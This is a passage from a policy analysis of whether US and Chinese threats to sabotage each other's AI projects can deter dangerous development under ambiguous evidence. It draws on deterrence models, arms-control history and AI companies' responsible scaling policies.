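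Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until somebody develops AGI, with some return on investment in each round. Countries can then cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This works best if AGI seems distant and if going slowly together yields higher returns in the meantime than racing. They say that such punishment requires a way to detect cheating, but they don't model false alarms, and a single one would end cooperation for good. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, cooperation would survive 20 rounds only about 36 per cent of the time.

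Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), does include sabotage. In his first model, the economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Repetition can help countries cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model, so its effect evidently depends on a model's other assumptions. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's models when he adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. He doesn't add unclear evidence or an earlier pledge.

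His first result seems to support the forecast that states would sabotage each other anyway. It also counts against red lines, because if sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, a rival that respects the line will still be sabotaged and gains nothing by complying. Schelling pointed out that deterrence needs an assurance as well as a threat. Abecassis has often seen something like this in tabletop exercises about AI, where the American and Chinese players covertly disrupt each other's projects and both continue more slowly. He calls it a limited sample, but in those games sabotage had become routine, and no one could tell from it where a line was any longer.

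### What better intelligence would and wouldn't settle

Some of the dispute over MAIM is about facts that governments may eventually learn. If a recursion took two years and inspectors could watch it happen, the critics would have to drop their objections about hidden projects and lack of warning. The fear of secret arming in Debs and Monteiro's model would mostly disappear too. If a recursion took a few days, Hendrycks and Khoja would have to abandon their preferred line, since nobody could investigate a report or escalate in stages in that time. They already acknowledge that governments might need earlier lines with wider safety margins.

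Other disagreements would remain even if both governments had inspectors in every laboratory. If the inspectors reported that AI did 95 per cent of the research, leaders would still have to decide whether that was too much. Leaders would also need to know whether a limited attack would make the rival stop or hit back, whether the rival believed that compliance would keep it safe, and how far their own public threat was pushing them to act. The nuclear and chemical cases offer at least some evidence on these questions about how threats work.

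The Iranian case suggests that escalation ladders can fail to prevent war. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Iran were at war, although inspectors had measured Iran's uranium far more precisely than anyone can measure a rival's AI.

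## Can a commitment be worded to leave room for doubt?

A government can word a pledge so that a doubtful report doesn't oblige it to attack. It can promise to respond only to clear evidence, to consult or inspect before doing anything else, or never to attack a rival's AI projects. Nobody seems to have tested these wordings on officials. Support for them comes from formal models, the history of arms control and, more loosely, companies' experience with thresholds for their own AI systems.

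### Answering only clear evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a government that faces cyberattacks and can't be sure who is behind them. The government may detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one or blame the wrong party. It gains by retaliating against the attacker but loses if it retaliates against someone innocent.

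A government that decides after an attack weighs only what it would gain and lose by retaliating, because retaliation can't undo the attack. A government that commits itself in advance also counts the attacks its threat will deter. Baliga and colleagues prove that the best commitment never makes any attacker more likely to attack. Under that commitment, the government retaliates more after at least some signals, and it can retaliate less after others. In one of their examples, with a single potential attacker, the government commits to ignoring the ambiguous signal.

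| What the government sees | Chance after an attack | Chance with no attack | Retaliation if it decides afterwards | Retaliation if it commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1/6 | 1/2 | Never | Never |
| An ambiguous signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 of the time | Never |
| A clear signal | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 of the time | 3/4 of the time |

The ambiguous signal is equally likely whether or not anyone attacks, so retaliating after it deters nobody. Only retaliation after the clear signal makes attacking riskier than holding back. If the government decides afterwards, an attack raises the chance of retaliation by (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2, or 1/6. Under the commitment, an attack raises it by (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4, or 1/4. The attacker loses 1 if the government retaliates and is equally likely to gain 1/4 or 1 from attacking, so the commitment is just strong enough to deter an attacker who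 would gain 1/4.

Even this commitment would often punish the innocent. The attacker has an opportunity half the time and, once the threat is in place, takes it only when the gain is 1, so attacks happen in a quarter of all cases. A clear signal follows a real attack in 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of cases and appears without an attack in 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, so half the clear signals are false alarms. The government will sometimes have to retaliate when it would rather not, which is a mild version of Sagan's commitment trap.

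*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) advises states to retaliate aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and hold back when it isn't. A government could also be vague about its ability to retaliate instead of about what would trigger retaliation. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), Welburn, Grana and Schwindt find that a defender that can't reliably identify attackers can sometimes deter them by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate.

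An AI pledge would have to define what counts as clear evidence. "High confidence" would be a poor standard, since American agencies used that label for their findings on chemical weapons use in Syria both in June 2013, when Obama sent aid, and in August, when he decided to strike. Naming the type of evidence, such as an inspectors' report or two independent sources inside the project, would give officials less room to adjust the standard under pressure, but the rival would also learn what to hide.

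### Better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that better intelligence, which would seem to make clear signals more common, can encourage attacks when the government has made no commitment. In their example, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. The United States sees a signal pointing to North Korean servers in three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases without an attack.

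American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. It appears in a third of the attacks that had previously produced the server signal. If North Korea kept attacking at the same rate, the probability of a real attack after a server signal without the code would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, too low for Washington to retaliate. North Korea takes advantage by raising its attack rate to one third.

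Intelligence about AI could have the same effect. If analysts learned to recognise one unmistakable sign of a dangerous project, a rival whose project didn't show it might feel safer continuing. A government could avoid this by committing in advance to respond as it would have before the discovery. By contrast, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if a government can't tell who carried them out. In another example, Iran starts detecting every Israeli attack but mistakes many for Saudi ones. It becomes too unsure to retaliate against either country, so both attack whenever they can. A government that finds a huge rented data centre could have a similar problem, because it may not know whose model is running there.

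The same model gives reason to doubt escalation ladders that begin with mild sabotage. Giving a government a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because the government will be tempted to use that weapon whenever it is unsure, and attackers will expect a milder punishment. In the model, a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but this leaves out many reasons not to use one.

### When the signal concerns a capability

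In the cyber model, the government decides what to do after the attack is over. It may lose some deterrence by ignoring an ambiguous signal, but that won't make the attack any worse. If the signal is about a rival's unfinished AI system, ignoring it could give the rival time to finish the system. Baliga and colleagues leave uncertainty about attackers' capabilities to future research.

In the earlier example, the government prefers to act when the probability that a programme is dangerous exceeds 0.30. If 20 in 100 suspicious programmes are dangerous, and an ambiguous report turns up for 40 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, the probability after such a report is 0.33. This is above the government's threshold, so a promise to wait for clear evidence would be hard to keep.

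If the threat to respond to clear evidence led states to make half of the dangerous programmes harmless, only 10 in 100 would still be dangerous. The probability of danger after the same report would then be 0.18, and the government would be content to wait. The promise to ignore weak evidence is therefore easiest to keep when the threat to respond to strong evidence works. Nobody knows whether that threat would work for AI, and a government that doubted it would have good reason to break its promise.

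Clear evidence may also come too late. Other states might be sure that a laboratory had a secret model only once its government used it, and a state that had pledged to wait for such proof would in effect have accepted the model. Wording that requires clear evidence therefore works better for threats against using a dangerous system than for threats against developing one.

### Promising to check first

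A government could instead promise to respond to a worrying report first by asking for an explanation or an inspection. It can keep that promise even on very weak evidence, since asking does little harm. Voters could still punish a leader for failing to ask, but the leader wouldn't have to attack to keep the promise. The United States and China could use their new incident channel for such questions.

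Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that any deal to limit arms needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage. If enough access to reassure one side would endanger the other, no deal will hold. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

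In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with anything from sanctions to war. Spies and satellites alone can support a deal if, leaving aside the discounting of future gains:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. The work costs k, and success gives the arming state G more than it would get if the deal collapsed. S is what the two states save together by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward a state that cheats expects to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

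Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If each period of secret work has a 5 per cent chance of success, spies need to detect about 16 per cent of attempts for the deal to hold. If the chance is 10 per cent, they need to detect about 39 per cent. Fast AI progress would therefore push governments towards more intrusive inspections, which are the most likely to expose secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would exploit them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement limited large warships, which countries could count through espionage.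 Most Cold War agreements also covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself.

A pledge to check before acting can go wrong if the other side refuses inspection, as Iraq did. A government that had promised to treat a refusal as proof of guilt would have been wrong about Iraq's weapons. An AI laboratory would have at least as much reason as Iraq to refuse, because an inspector who learned enough to judge its models might also learn how to copy them or where to sabotage the site. A safer pledge would commit the government to respond to a refusal with more questions or trade restrictions, without promising force.

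Governments could follow the warship example and limit only what they can observe from outside, such as the size of data centres. That would protect secrets, but data centres are a weak guide to what AI can do. In the model, the monitoring state can also miss real arming but never mistakes harmless work for arming. This is too optimistic for AI, because a state could easily make that mistake when it sees a data centre full of chips.

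### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington could adopt this commitment as official doctrine and back it with transparency about its military posture. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for commitments alone to remove their fears, but he sees the commitments as a base for further agreements.

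The pledge adds a penalty for acting on a false alarm, so it should make a government wait for better evidence. In the running example, a penalty of 20 raised the action threshold from 0.30 to 0.42. Of the three wordings, only this one has direct experimental support for a political penalty, because Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved of a president who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. But nobody has asked voters about a broken promise not to sabotage AI.

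Mazarr emphasizes resilience more than the promise. If a country can withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks and strike back afterwards, a missed threat does it less harm. Suppose resilience reduces that harm from 70 to 40. The threshold rises to 30/70, or 0.43, even without a promise. Adding the penalty of 20 for a false alarm raises it to 50/90, or 0.56.

He also wants the best possible intelligence about foreign AI, but his methods for protecting American AI include hiding and dispersing it. If China protected its projects the same way, American analysts would have more trouble seeing them and might become more alarmed.

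A state that pledges restraint also gives up whatever deterrence a threat of sabotage would have provided. An exception for imminent danger would restore some of it, but officials would have to judge whether the exception applied using the same doubtful evidence that had worried them.

### What makes restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became strong enough to do so. Unlike Mazarr's pledge, which restrains a government tempted to attack a rival's AI, this promise restrains the leading country to give its rivals less reason to attack.

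A promise is more believable if breaking it would hurt the country that made it. CSET describes four kinds of costly signal and suggests examples for AI. Patell and Guest find a problem with each kind when a country that expects to become dominant uses it to promise restraint.

| Signal | When the government pays | CSET's example for AI | Problem found by Patell and Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Public policy statements | A dominant country may not fear punishment |
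| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Large testing facilities | An aggressive country would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Tools to account for chips in data centres | An aggressive country would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a chance to recover it | More interpretable AI models | The stake may be too small to matter |

Two problems explain most of the table. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a cost that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a country's aims can change with its leaders or as dominance comes within reach, so a rival that believes the current president might still fear the next one.

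Voters may not do much to hold leaders to their commitments either. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. But they also cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs, the domestic political penalties for breaking a commitment, can make assurances credible.

Their most concrete idea for a reducible cost is to keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The host would have to act quickly, because an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. Washington seems very unlikely to accept this at present, and they acknowledge that such schemes are far outside normal policy.

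A more ordinary option is to strengthen Congress's oversight of covert action. The president must normally inform the intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may notify only a few congressional leaders. Tighter rules would suit Mazarr's pledge particularly well, because legislators could object to secret sabotage before it happened.

A promise can help even if rivals don't fully believe it. Suppose Chinese officials see a 50 per cent chance that decisive dominance through AI is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would achieve it if it is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that America would then threaten China's survival. They would put the overall chance of such a threat at 15 per cent. If American reassurance reduced the last figure to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent, and a government that would attack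 at 10 per cent would wait.

Reassurance can become an ambiguous signal. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might suggest that such weapons were close. CSET says that governments and companies can strengthen each other's signals by sending compatible messages. A president's promise of restraint would be less convincing if American laboratories were telling investors that they would soon be far ahead of every competitor.

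### How AI developers treated their own thresholds

AI companies have tried conditional pledges about dangerous capabilities, though only for their own models. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model passed certain capability levels. Under one past version of the policy, the company could deploy a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold or if the stricter safeguards were in place. Anthropic therefore didn't need proof that a model was dangerous before applying those safeguards.

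That wording was useful because the evidence turned out to be unclear. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI, which has a broadly similar framework, has also applied safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

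Anthropic also had to revise a threshold similar to the one MAIM's supporters favour. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. If a company has to revise such a threshold for models it can test every day, two rival governments would probably struggle to agree on one.

Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its firmer commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the pledge, but it gives three reasons for rewriting the policy: ambiguous evidence had weakened the public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements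 alone. The company now publishes safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding" and will grade itself on. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* presents capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointed out that the company had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A government could include the same escape clause in a restraint pledge. But it would then need evidence of whether its rival was also holding back, and that evidence might be as doubtful as the evidence about the rival's AI capability.

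The companies' precautions are a poor model for threats against a rival, mainly because an unnecessary precaution does much less harm than a mistaken attack. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do a company 2 units of harm and leaving a dangerous model unprotected does 70. The company should apply the safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 2/72, or about 0.03, compared with 0.30 for sabotage in the earlier example. Unlike an attack, safeguards are also reversible, since a company can remove them after further tests.

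Developers can examine their own models at length, but a foreign government may never see the model it fears, so it could hardly ever rule out that a large, secretive laboratory had crossed a capability threshold. Being unable to rule this out is a sensible reason for a company to add safeguards, and for a government to improve its defences or ask its rival a question. If it were also enough to trigger sabotage, almost every large AI project in the rival country would be a potential target.
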